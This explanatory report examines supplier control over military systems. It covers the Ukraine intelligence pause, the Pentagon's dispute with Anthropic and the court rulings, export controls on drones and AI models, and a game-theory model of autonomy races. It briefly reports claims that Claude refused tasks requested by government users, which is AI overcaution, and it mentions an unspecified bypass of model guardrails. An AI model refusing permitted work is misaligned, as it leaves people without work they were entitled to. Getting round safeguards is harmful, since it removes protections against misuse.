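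### The intelligence pause of March 2025

On 5 March 2025 CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. President Trump had suspended weapons deliveries two days earlier, after a public quarrel with President Zelensky in the White House. On 7 March the satellite company Maxar said the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts in a programme that supplied its images. The United States lifted the pause on 11 March, when Ukrainian negotiators in Jeddah accepted a proposed 30-day ceasefire.

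The pause in American intelligence sharing lasted about a week and coincided with a Ukrainian retreat in Russia's Kursk region, part of which Ukraine had held since August 2024. On 8 March 2025 Russian soldiers crawled through a disused gas pipeline to attack near Sudzha, the main town there, and on 13 March Russia's defence ministry announced its capture. Ukraine had relied on American intelligence to see Russian aircraft taking off and to aim long-range rockets. Officers told Time magazine that the pause had done the most harm in Kursk, and one blamed it for hundreds of Ukrainian deaths.

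Nobody has published evidence outsiders could use to check that number. Ukraine's position in Kursk had also been weakening for weeks because Russian drones were attacking its main supply road. The pause probably increased Ukraine's losses during the retreat, but Ukraine might well have lost Sudzha anyway.

A government that supplies targeting data can restrict the use of weapons it did not make. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that since late spring the Pentagon had used a review procedure to stop Ukraine from firing American ATACMS missiles into Russia. Under the same procedure, an American official could also block strikes with the Storm Shadow missiles Britain had supplied, because Ukraine relied on American data to target them.

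### Does losing the link stop the weapon?

The boats off Sevastopol could not find a ship without an operator, so they were useless as weapons once they lost their connection. If Ukraine had fitted them with software that recognized warships, the same refusal might have left them to attack with nobody watching. Musk could not have told from the network which kind of boat he was disconnecting.

The further drones fly, the more it matters what they do after losing their satellite link. If one of Azov's modified long-range Hornets lost its link halfway through its flight, it could have at least an hour of flying left. A setting its users chose before launch would determine whether it spent that time searching for lorries or came down in a field.

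A supplier's shut-off makes autonomy more attractive than jamming does, because a jammer covers a limited area while a supplier can disconnect a whole front for months. A general who expects a shut-off can buy a second satellite service, keep operators close enough to use ordinary radio, or let the drone's software make more of the decisions. The software may be the cheapest of the three. A supplier that cuts links to keep out of a war may therefore push its customer towards weapons that need no human at all. No public evidence shows that the Starlink limits had this effect in Ukraine, where jamming was already a strong enough reason to pursue autonomy.

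When a supplier cuts off intelligence, the operator still approves strikes but knows less about the targets. An operator who knows from a satellite picture taken that morning that a depot is full of ammunition can judge a strike much better than one with a picture from last week. Under the campaigners' standard of meaningful human control, a supplier can therefore weaken control without changing the weapon or its "confirm" button. Drones that navigate by comparing the ground with stored satellite images also need recent pictures, because fires, floods and shelling change the ground.

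### Anthropic's two limits

Whether machines should select targets was central to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, but it had little to do with the Starlink and intelligence cases. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest public account of how the dispute began.

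American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 its terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using the model and had no technical means to enforce them.

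In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, including one on autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The objection to autonomous weapons was therefore largely about the technology at the time, and a better model might have resolved it.

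One proposed compromise seems to have made matters worse. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a limit. Michael later called this a demand for an approval role in the operational chain of decisions. The judge in California, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy. But Michael's discomfort is understandable, because the calls would have added an extra human to the loop during an attack, a company employee with no knowledge of the battle and no place in the chain of command.

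On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to agree. If it did not, the Pentagon would declare the company a *supply chain risk*, which lets officials exclude a supplier from military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin noted that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that national security depended on it.

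Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract wording, saying the two sides were "very close".

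### Two courts and the kill switch

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having courts manage the military's AI purchases during an active conflict. In their order, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) published, they wrote that the designation was made because Anthropic refused to authorize the two prohibited uses.

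Anthropic won in California on 27 August, when Lin set aside one of the company's two designations as a supply chain risk. That designation was made under a law covering the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The other designation, under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, was still in force.

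The Washington court upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. It decided that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

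The judges also disagreed about what it means for a supplier to have a kill switch. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during operations, but Lin found no support for this. Anthropic delivers a finished model, which the Pentagon or its contractor installs, and after that the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The Pentagon and the cloud provider must test any new version before it completely replaces the old one. By August the government had largely backed away from its claim about backdoor access.

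The majority in Washington looked further ahead, to future versions of Claude. Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", in Judge Gregory Katsas's words. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that restrictions trained into Claude had also stopped it more than once from doing tasks that government users requested. One such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, not the government version, and Lin found no sign of malice in the incident.

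Both courts had a factual basis for their views. A supplier cannot switch off a model on a customer's isolated servers, but an army that wants next year's model has to accept the behavior trained into it. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin's findings suggest that a sudden remote shutdown of an installed model is very unlikely. A refusal in the middle of a task is more plausible, though the Pentagon could test each version for refusals.

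Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deception and subversion, not at a contractor who openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

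### What the dispute means for other armies

The ruling could change the products American companies sell to foreign armies, even though it does not regulate those armies. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department. A contractor that sells planning software both to the Pentagon and abroad might maintain one version with Claude and one without, or might find it cheaper to remove Claude everywhere. NATO, for example, bought a version of Maven, the American company Palantir's targeting software, in 2025. If Palantir changed the model inside such a product, allied officers could find that the software ranked targets differently or refused different requests because of a dispute that did not involve their governments.

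The dispute also gives AI companies a strong reason to drop limits on autonomous weapons before the Pentagon asks. If they use the same contract for foreign customers, those customers lose a limit that their own governments may never have written down. A company could instead keep stricter terms abroad, which would give an ally less freedom than the Pentagon to use the same model. Companies rarely publish their military contracts, so it is hard to tell which is happening.

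A foreign defence minister could make almost the same argument as the majority. If the US government cannot accept that an American company might restrict a model US soldiers need, other governments that rely on American models have more reason to worry, because both the company and the US government can restrict those models.

### The licence letter of June 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing two other models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites reports that somebody had found a way around the models' safety guardrails, which exposed their ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The reported reason for the requirement was therefore the risk of cyberattack,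 not autonomous weapons.

The letter did not technically ban foreign use, but Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everybody, including Americans. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and some firms' automated work stopped mid-task.

The Commerce Department relaxed the rule in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialized model. Apart from them, only approved American institutions could use it. Fable has been available abroad again since 1 July, with tighter guardrails. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's August account, Mythos was still restricted. It is unclear whether the terms for Mythos have changed since.

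Legal commentators considered this the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. Earlier controls had covered shipments of chips or transfers of a model's weights, and foreign use of American software over the internet had generally not counted as an export. The department published no criteria for its decision and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

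Nobody has reported that a weapon stopped working because of the letter. Language models mostly help armies with planning, intelligence and software, so losing them suddenly would disrupt headquarters before it affected drones. An analyst who had been checking a model's list of likely targets would have to compile the list by hand. That puts more human judgment into each target, but it takes longer, and a commander in a hurry may accept a worse list. The staff might also turn to a model whose weights anyone can download. Neither Washington nor the developer could then switch it off or stop the army from removing its safeguards.

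### No off switch for American forces

A week before the licence letter, the president had ordered agencies to deny suppliers this kind of power over American forces. NSPM-11, the June memorandum that also ordered the rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend. They must also ensure that none can disable, degrade or materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

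The sentence leaves some doubt about whether a company may keep an off switch that works only with official permission. Read strictly, the memorandum forbids the capability to disable a system and mentions approval only for modifications. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a summary issued with it, applies the approval condition to disabling too. The looser reading seems more sensible, because somebody should be able to stop the software quickly if the company discovers that it mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles.

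Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy. This rule also covers subcontractors, and it can apply to a company that has no way to switch off its product. The head of an agency can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its advice to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets the rule as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

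Foreign buyers of American systems get no equivalent protection. The memorandum covers systems that American forces depend on, and it limits companies, not the US government. A foreign army has to accept the ordinary licence conditions and the risk that Washington can stop updates, data and spare parts. Since June 2026, Washington can also stop access to AI models.

The F-35 fighter shows how a supplier could weaken an exported weapon without a kill switch. After the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, politicians in several European countries asked whether it could also disable the F-35s their countries had bought. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that there was no kill switch, and no public evidence contradicts it. But the aircraft identifies enemy radars using *mission data files*, which most foreign users obtain through laboratories in the United States.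 A squadron that stopped receiving new files could still fly, but it would gradually get worse at telling radars apart, and its pilots would have less reliable information when deciding whether to fire.

Under the standard in NSPM-11, the American government would reject many of the arrangements that its own customers accept. Every government wants to control its own weapons and influence other countries' weapons, so this isn't exactly hypocrisy. But it makes it harder for American officials to tell an ally not to worry about depending on a supplier.

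### Should suppliers be able to switch weapons off?

The first argument for a shut-off is that a supplier that sees misuse of its service can act the same day, without waiting for inspectors. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, seven weeks after The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft was enforcing its own terms of service against an army at war, without an order from Israel or the United States.

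A customer may be able to get around a shut-off by switching suppliers. In the same case, the Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article and apparently planned to use Amazon's. A shut-off works best when the customer has no second supplier, as with Starlink, but that is also when it is most dangerous. It is a poor way to deal with one bad unit if it cuts off communications for the whole front, including medics, air defence crews and people trying to call off a mistaken strike.

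Critics also object to who makes the decision. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a Washington policy institute that disagreed with Lin, Thayer (2026) argues that an AI supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The objection is stronger for allies. An American general can appeal to the American president, but a Ukrainian general who loses a connection may have no one to appeal to. Neither Ukrainian nor American voters had a say in Musk's choices in 2022.

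Governments are more accountable than companies but not necessarily more concerned with the laws of war. The intelligence pause was meant to bring Ukraine to the negotiating table, and the order to resume normal sharing came when Ukrainian negotiators agreed to a ceasefire. Ukraine could not have avoided the pause by keeping better control of its weapons. No government in these cases threatened to withdraw a service unless a person approved each strike. Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare came closest to such a condition, and the company's own government punished it for setting that limit.

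A shut-off is also a security risk. An enemy who learns how to trigger it can disarm the army that relies on it, so a prudent buyer will look for the mechanism and remove it. Even a switch that is never used can lead buyers to seek alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Europe paid for its own navigation satellites partly because the United States, its ally for decades, could deny it access to GPS.

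A supplier that wants to keep people in control could design a much narrower switch, one that disables only the mode in which a drone selects targets by itself and leaves navigation, video and the operator's "confirm" button working. That mode could also shut off unless the drone received a new authorization code every few weeks. The buyer would still have a usable weapon during a dispute with the supplier. Cutting the data link has almost the opposite effect, because it removes the operator and leaves whatever the drone can do by itself.

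## Do strict export rules restrain buyers or send them to other suppliers?

The strictest export rule a country can apply is to refuse a sale. During the 2010s the United States refused to sell large armed drones to most of the governments that wanted them, and several of those governments bought from China instead. Turkey, which was also refused, built its own and became the largest seller. This is the best-documented precedent for exports of AI-enabled weapons, but it is imperfect because crews fly these drones by remote control and a person releases each missile. The drone sales are good evidence about who gets a weapon after a refusal, but we can learn little from them about whether anyone would approve an AI-enabled weapon's attacks.

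### A missile rule applied to drones

The refusals resulted largely from the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States and six other countries founded in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. The regime's strictest category, Category I, includes any drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), members should have "a strong presumption to deny" such exports, whatever their purpose, and approve them only on "rare occasions". Members have more freedom with Category II, which includes drones with the same minimum range but a smaller payload.

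In *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a 2020 article reprinted in Majalla, the political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann explain that a missile agreement covered drones because many drones in 1987 flew one way, as targets in missile tests. The American Reaper flies for many hours, fires its missiles and returns, which makes it much more like an aircraft than a missile. But it can carry well over 500 kilograms, so it fell into Category I, while the agreement didn't cover fighter jets with pilots. The United States could therefore find it easier to sell a country an F-16 than a Reaper.

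Many military drones fall below the regime's strictest limit. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 carries about 150 kilograms, and China says the drones it exports fall just short of Category I. Small loitering munitions such as the Hornet carry far less, so the strong presumption of denial doesn't apply to the weapons for which the human role is most in doubt.

### Where refused buyers went

Around 2014 the United States turned down Jordan's request for Predator drones, and within about two years Jordan had armed CH-4 drones from China. Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also bought armed Chinese drones. Turkey wanted armed American drones, but members of Congress resisted. Turkey developed its own drone, the TB2, which first fired a missile in a test in 2015. It also wanted its own arms industry, so it might have built the TB2 anyway, but the refusal gave it another reason to build it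 quickly.

*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) is the main quantitative study of which countries acquired armed drones. The researchers assembled a global dataset covering 1994 to 2019 and examined separately which countries pursued armed drones and which obtained them. Until 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely both to pursue armed drones and to obtain them. The researchers attribute the change to China's entry into the market, which removed an obstacle that had mostly held back non-democracies. Security threats such as terrorism also mattered, and governments that sought status were more likely to pursue the drones.

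According to their earlier article, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them by 2019, and 11 of them bought from China. Nine of those 11 were not democracies when they first acquired the drones. Over the same years, the United States sold armed drones only to France. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones.

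The timing fits the explanation well, but after 2011 the Arab uprisings and the war against the Islamic State also gave many non-democratic governments new reasons to want armed drones, just as China began to offer them. The counts also don't show how many of China's 11 customers had first asked the United States, and a government that never wanted an American drone, or could not have afforded one, is not a refused buyer. The study therefore supports the claim that a new supplier changes who gets a weapon, but it does not measure what fraction of refused buyers found a substitute.

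Some buyers may have preferred China because it attached fewer conditions. American policy from 2015 required recipients to follow the law of war and human rights law, and not to use armed drones unlawfully against their own people. Even France at one point needed American permission to deploy its Reapers. Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general quoted in the Majalla article, saw an advantage in China making no demands about other governments' internal policies. A strict end-use condition can therefore send a buyer to another supplier, as a refusal can, although the buyer makes the choice.

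Later data show that China could lose customers too. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from a Washington think tank, records 633 transfers of armed and unarmed military drones between 1995 and September 2023. From 2018 on, China, Turkey and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made 65% of these sales, China 26% and the United States 8%. In 2022 six countries acquired military drones for the first time, and all six bought Turkish TB2s. Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) reports that Chinese exports of large drones declined as Turkey took over the market.

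CNAS attributes Turkey's success with these customers to fast delivery and the publicity from the TB2's use in wars. Stricter Chinese export rules were not the cause. Some of the new owners, such as Poland, were democracies, so the gap that Horowitz and colleagues found may well have narrowed after 2019.

### Washington loosens the rule

From 2017 the United States proposed that the regime's members relax the rule for some drones. In July 2020 the Trump administration acted alone and began to treat certain Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. The presumption of denial then no longer applied to the Reaper. The Biden administration kept the policy.

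In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review requests for drones case by case, much as it reviews requests for fighter aircraft. CNAS (2017) had recommended something similar, but wanted armed drones to go to close partners that agreed to principles for their proper use. The official aim in 2025 was more commercial. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites an American official who wanted the United States to become the leading supplier instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China. The change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers, although it is unclear whether that sale has gone through.

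A supplier that loses customers because of strict export rules may not win them back by relaxing those rules. American sales of armed drones did not recover after the United States loosened its interpretation of the missile regime in 2020, at least through 2023, when CNAS found that the country still rarely exported them. This suggests that the regime was not the only obstacle. A Reaper costs several times as much as a TB2, and Congress can still object to large sales. Buyers who have trained crews and stocked missiles for a Turkish drone also have little reason to start again with an American one.

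### How much does one supplier's refusal achieve?

The effect of an export ban depends on the exporter's market share and on how many of its customers find another seller. In a hypothetical example, 100 governments each want to buy a batch of drones this year, and 40 of them would buy from state A. If A stops exporting and 75% of those 40 find another seller, 30 still get drones and 10 go without. Total transfers fall by 10%, from 100 to 90.

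In general, the percentage fall in transfers equals A's market share multiplied by the fraction of refused buyers who find no substitute. Here that is 40% × 25% = 10%. If A had only a tenth of the market, its refusal could reduce transfers by at most 10%, even if none of its customers found another drone.

Both numbers change over time. In the first year after the refusal, perhaps only a quarter of A's 40 customers can find a substitute, and transfers fall by 30%. The 30 governments still without a supplier are then a market for new manufacturers. As they appear, A's refusal has less effect each year.

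The total also doesn't show the effect on human control. Suppose A's drones have a "confirm" lock, so they can't attack until a human approves, while other suppliers' drones can attack without approval. Before A stops exporting, 60 governments get drones without a lock. Afterwards 90 do, because 30 of A's customers switch to other suppliers. The number of governments that get drones falls by 10%, from 100 to 90, but the number that get unlocked ones rises by 50%.

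This assumes that A's customers would have left the lock in place. If some would have removed it, A has to compare the share of its customers who would remove the lock with the share who would find an unlocked drone elsewhere if A refused to sell. If the second share is 75%, refusal lowers the number of governments with unlocked drones only if more than 75% of A's customers would have removed the lock. So a supplier that can build a strong lock has a better case for selling than one that relies on a promise. If A's drones have no lock, this argument for selling them fails.

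### Parts, software and open models

The same calculation gives different answers for different products. The figures below are again invented.

| What state A refuses to export | A's share of the market | Refused buyers who find a substitute | Fall in total supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large armed drones, when few others make them | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| The same drones, ten years later | 40% | 75% | 10% |
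| Small commercial processors | 80% | 95% | 4% |
| Target-recognition software | 40% | 90% | 4% |
| A model whose weights anyone can download | 40% | 100% | 0% |

A buyer who is refused a processor may get the same product through a reseller in a third country instead of finding a substitute. Russia's drone manufacturers apparently got American Nvidia modules this way. When this happens, a large market share gives the exporting country much less control than it seems to.

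Export rules that deny a group military drones don't always stop it from getting drones, because some groups can build their own. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) describes rebels in Myanmar who built drones with 3-D printing, parts scavenged from Chinese commercial products, and advice they found online.

American officials have partly accepted this argument. A Commerce Department rule of August 2026 eased controls on civilian and dual-use drones, including their components and software. The law firm Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* explains that the rule accounts for once-sensitive items that are now available worldwide. The rule raised the flight time at which one national-security control applies from 30 minutes to three hours, according to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026).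 But the department tightened controls for some countries, particularly those under sanctions or embargoes.

A single software leak can weaken export rules, because the thief can make unlimited copies regardless of how many buyers the exporting country refused. An article in The National Interest describes a future autonomous fighter whose combat software a smuggler could carry out on a hard drive. But the article also notes that software tuned to one aircraft's engines, sensors and weapons may be useless in another. A stolen program for recognizing tanks would probably be easier to reuse than one for flying a particular jet, though it too would need adjusting to a new camera.

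Once a developer has published a model's weights, A can no longer withhold the model. Even if A had blocked publication, buyers might have used a comparable open model from another country. A can still withhold the data and testing that turn a general model into a dependable weapon, such as labelled thermal images and trials in bad weather. The National Interest points out that people can find instructions online for an autonomous paintball turret, but a weapon that copes with fog and partly hidden tanks is much harder to build.

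Refusing to export this work may therefore leave the buyer with a weapon that still selects targets but makes more mistakes. That would slow down an army that insists on reliability, but an army that doesn't care might use the weapon anyway. Civilians would then be at greater risk, such as a farmer whose load of pipe looks like a missile launcher.

### African buyers and their suppliers

African governments import most of their advanced weapons, but many can choose between several suppliers. CNAS counts 84 drone transfers to Africa up to September 2023. Of these, 51 took place from 2020 onwards, more than in the previous 25 years. Many were transfers of Turkish TB2s. Ethiopia flew Turkish, Chinese and Iranian drones in the war that began in Tigray in 2020.

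The suppliers are also building longer-term relationships. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Is Africa the next frontier for autonomous weapons?*, Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms company, is working with Algeria, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, and a defence agreement reportedly requires it to set up factories in Nigeria. Turkey has a ten-year pact to arm and train Somalia's forces, and Russia has military-technical agreements with more than 40 African countries.

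Having several suppliers helps a government avoid any one supplier's conditions, but it still has little say over design because every drone on offer comes with software that someone else wrote. Sellers that ask few questions about human rights may still protect their own interests. İsmail Demir, as head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, spoke of a kill switch in exported drones to prevent their use against Turkey. Such a switch would not protect villagers from drone attacks in places where Turkey had no interest.

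The governments that would replace a strict supplier have also been reluctant to accept international rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries, including all of Africa by the institute's account, voted for a UN General Assembly resolution to open a new forum on regulating them. China, India, Iran, Turkey and Ukraine abstained, and Russia voted against. An abstention is weak evidence of what a government will export, and Turkish diplomats have spoken in favour of meaningful human control. Still, an African government that voted for regulation may find that none of its likely suppliers will commit to the rules it wants.

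Keeping a person in control would not by itself make the drones safe. The institute cites a Drone Wars UK estimate that drone strikes killed a minimum of nearly 1,000 civilians in 50 incidents in Africa between November 2021 and November 2024. These were conventional drones, which people operate.

### Ukraine becomes an exporter

Ukraine effectively banned arms exports in 2022 to keep weapons for its own army, but it is now reopening them and could become a major new supplier of drones. In October 2025 its government-backed defence technology cluster, Brave1, named naval drones, ground robots, turrets and drone navigation software as ready for export (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Ukraine-made drones, navigation software primed for first exports*). A government commission resumed work in February 2026 and approved the first licences (Sayenko Kharenko, *Ukraine launches controlled arms exports*).

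That spring President Zelensky announced a framework called Drone Deals. The army keeps first claim on production, and manufacturers may export the surplus, which he put at up to 50% of capacity in some areas (Livingstone, 2026, *Blacklists, corruption and frontline needs*). Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council said that by early July the country had signed six of these agreements, each for ten years, and that more than 20 other states were considering one (РНБО України, *Drone Deal*).

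A fast-track procedure approved on 1 July cuts the review of export applications from 90 days to 30. The foreign ministry draws up the list of partner countries, and the defence ministry lists the "critical" goods that nobody may export, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The government streamlines technology and weapons transfers under the Drone Deal*. The law firm CMS notes that the procedure covers software and technologies as well as weapons. Chambers' *New procedure for the export of weapons and defence technologies* puts the permit fee at 20–30%. LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026) reports that the fast track had not produced any permits three months after it opened.

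It is unclear whether Ukraine attaches any condition on autonomy to its arms exports. Its list of critical goods could block the export of some targeting software, and the guarantees it requires from foreign buyers could include a promise that a person will approve each strike. Officials would first have to decide what such a promise meant, since Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon. In public, they have mostly talked about who the partners are and whether the army has enough weapons.

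Ukraine also wants to export more than finished drones. David Aloian, who now chairs the export commission, said joint ventures matter more than selling ready-made products, according to The Star's *Exclusive-Ukraine's 2026 defence exports could hit 'several billion dollars', official says* (2026). A partner that builds the drones in its own factory may also learn to change their software. If Ukraine wants these drones to keep a "confirm" lock, it will have to negotiate that before handing over the source code.

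### What a refusal can still do

Supporters of strict export rules can answer that refusing to sell can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop every buyer. It might delay buyers, raise their costs, leave them with worse weapons or set a standard that other suppliers follow.

There is fairly good evidence that strict export rules delay buyers. The United States first fired missiles from a Predator in combat in 2001, yet a decade later only two other countries had armed drones. American limits on exports were only part of the reason, because the technology was also new and difficult. But armed drones spread after China began selling them, which suggests that a shortage of willing suppliers had held buyers back. The delay is likely to be shorter for software that an engineer can copy in minutes.

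Buyers that the United States refused generally did not pay more elsewhere, because Chinese and Turkish drones were cheaper than American ones, but some had trouble with the drones they bought. In 2019 a US inspector general reported that only one of Iraq's more than ten Chinese CH-4s was fully fit for missions, and Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale the same year. Saudi Arabia already had Chinese armed drones when it asked for more than 100 American Reapers in 2025, which suggests that it did not consider the Chinese drones an equal substitute. The United States was therefore able to keep its best systems from buyers for years, even though it could not stop them from getting armed drones elsewhere.

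Refusing to export the best systems is harder to defend when the weapons select their own targets, because the best system may also be the one least likely to confuse a bus with a military lorry. The National Interest suggests that if other states are going to adopt unreliable autonomous weapons, the United States might do better to help them test the weapons or to supply more reliable ones.

The missile regime's standard did reach beyond its members. China never joined, but it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines, and it still refers to the Category I limit when describing its export drones. The limit may have kept those drones smaller, but China still exported armed ones. Exceptions could also weaken the limit. In 2018 Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that relaxing the rule for drones could help justify relaxing it later for ballistic and cruise missiles.

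A standard requiring human approval would be harder to spread this way, because foreign officials can estimate a drone's range and payload from the outside but can't tell whether it waits for an operator's approval.

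## Does one country's removal of the human push its rivals to follow?

A state that buys nothing from a weapons producer may still have to fight that producer or one of its customers. No licence, contract or "confirm" lock links the two countries, so the producer's rules can affect that state only by changing what its generals expect to face. If they expect drones that attack without waiting for human approval, they may decide that their own drones can't wait either. There are good theoretical reasons to expect this, but no well-documented cases of a government giving up human approval because a rival had.

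### Why each side might fear being last

Suppose twenty drones will reach a warship within a minute, and its only operator needs five seconds to approve each shot. She can approve twelve shots, so at least eight drones get through. Software that fires by itself might stop them all. Autonomous weapons can also keep attacking when jamming cuts them off from their operators. Each side may therefore fear losing if it keeps a person approving attacks and its enemy doesn't.

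The advantage of speed depends on the task. Seconds matter when intercepting missiles, but much less when a drone is hunting parked fuel tankers. The argument for removing the human to gain speed is therefore strongest in air defence, where most targets are machines and the American directive already exempts many supervised weapons from senior review.

Russia and Ukraine are the closest thing to an observed race to remove human control. McAuliffe thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly operate on one battlefield within a few years. She worries that the incentives to use them will displace human decisions about proportionate force and the protection of civilians. But both armies face heavy jamming, so each would have a reason to automate even if the other never did.

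It is just as hard to tell rivalry from coincidence in the plans of the largest powers. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports that China and Russia planned to start major automation of their armed forces between 2028 and 2030, and that the United States planned to start sooner. The three countries may be reacting to each other, or the same technology may have become useful to all of them at about the same time.

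### The race as a game

State A is the drone producer from the earlier hypothetical case, and state D is a rival that buys nothing from it. Each decides whether to keep or remove human approval of attacks. The payoffs below are invented and measure how much better or worse off a state is than if both kept approval.

If only one state removes human approval, it gains 4 from faster attacks that are harder to jam, and its rival loses 6. The loss is larger because a defeated state may lose territory or its government. If both remove approval, these advantages cancel out. Any state that removes approval also loses 2 from the resulting accidents, such as strikes on its own troops, civilian deaths and fighting that nobody ordered.

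| | D keeps approval | D removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A: 0, D: 0 | A: −6, D: +2 |
| A removes approval | A: +2, D: −6 | A: −2, D: −2 |

If D keeps human approval, A gets 0 by keeping it too and 2 by removing it. If D removes approval, A gets −6 by keeping it and −2 by removing it. A does better by removing approval whatever D does, and so does D whatever A does. Both therefore remove it and get −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

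The gain from being the only country to remove human approval is *g*, the loss from being the only one to keep it is *l*, and the harm from accidents is *c*. A will remove approval while D keeps it if *g* is greater than *c*, and will follow D in removing it if *l* is greater than *c*.

| Situation | *g* | *l* | *c* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 6 | 2 | Both remove approval |
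| Software makes more mistakes | 4 | 6 | 5 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
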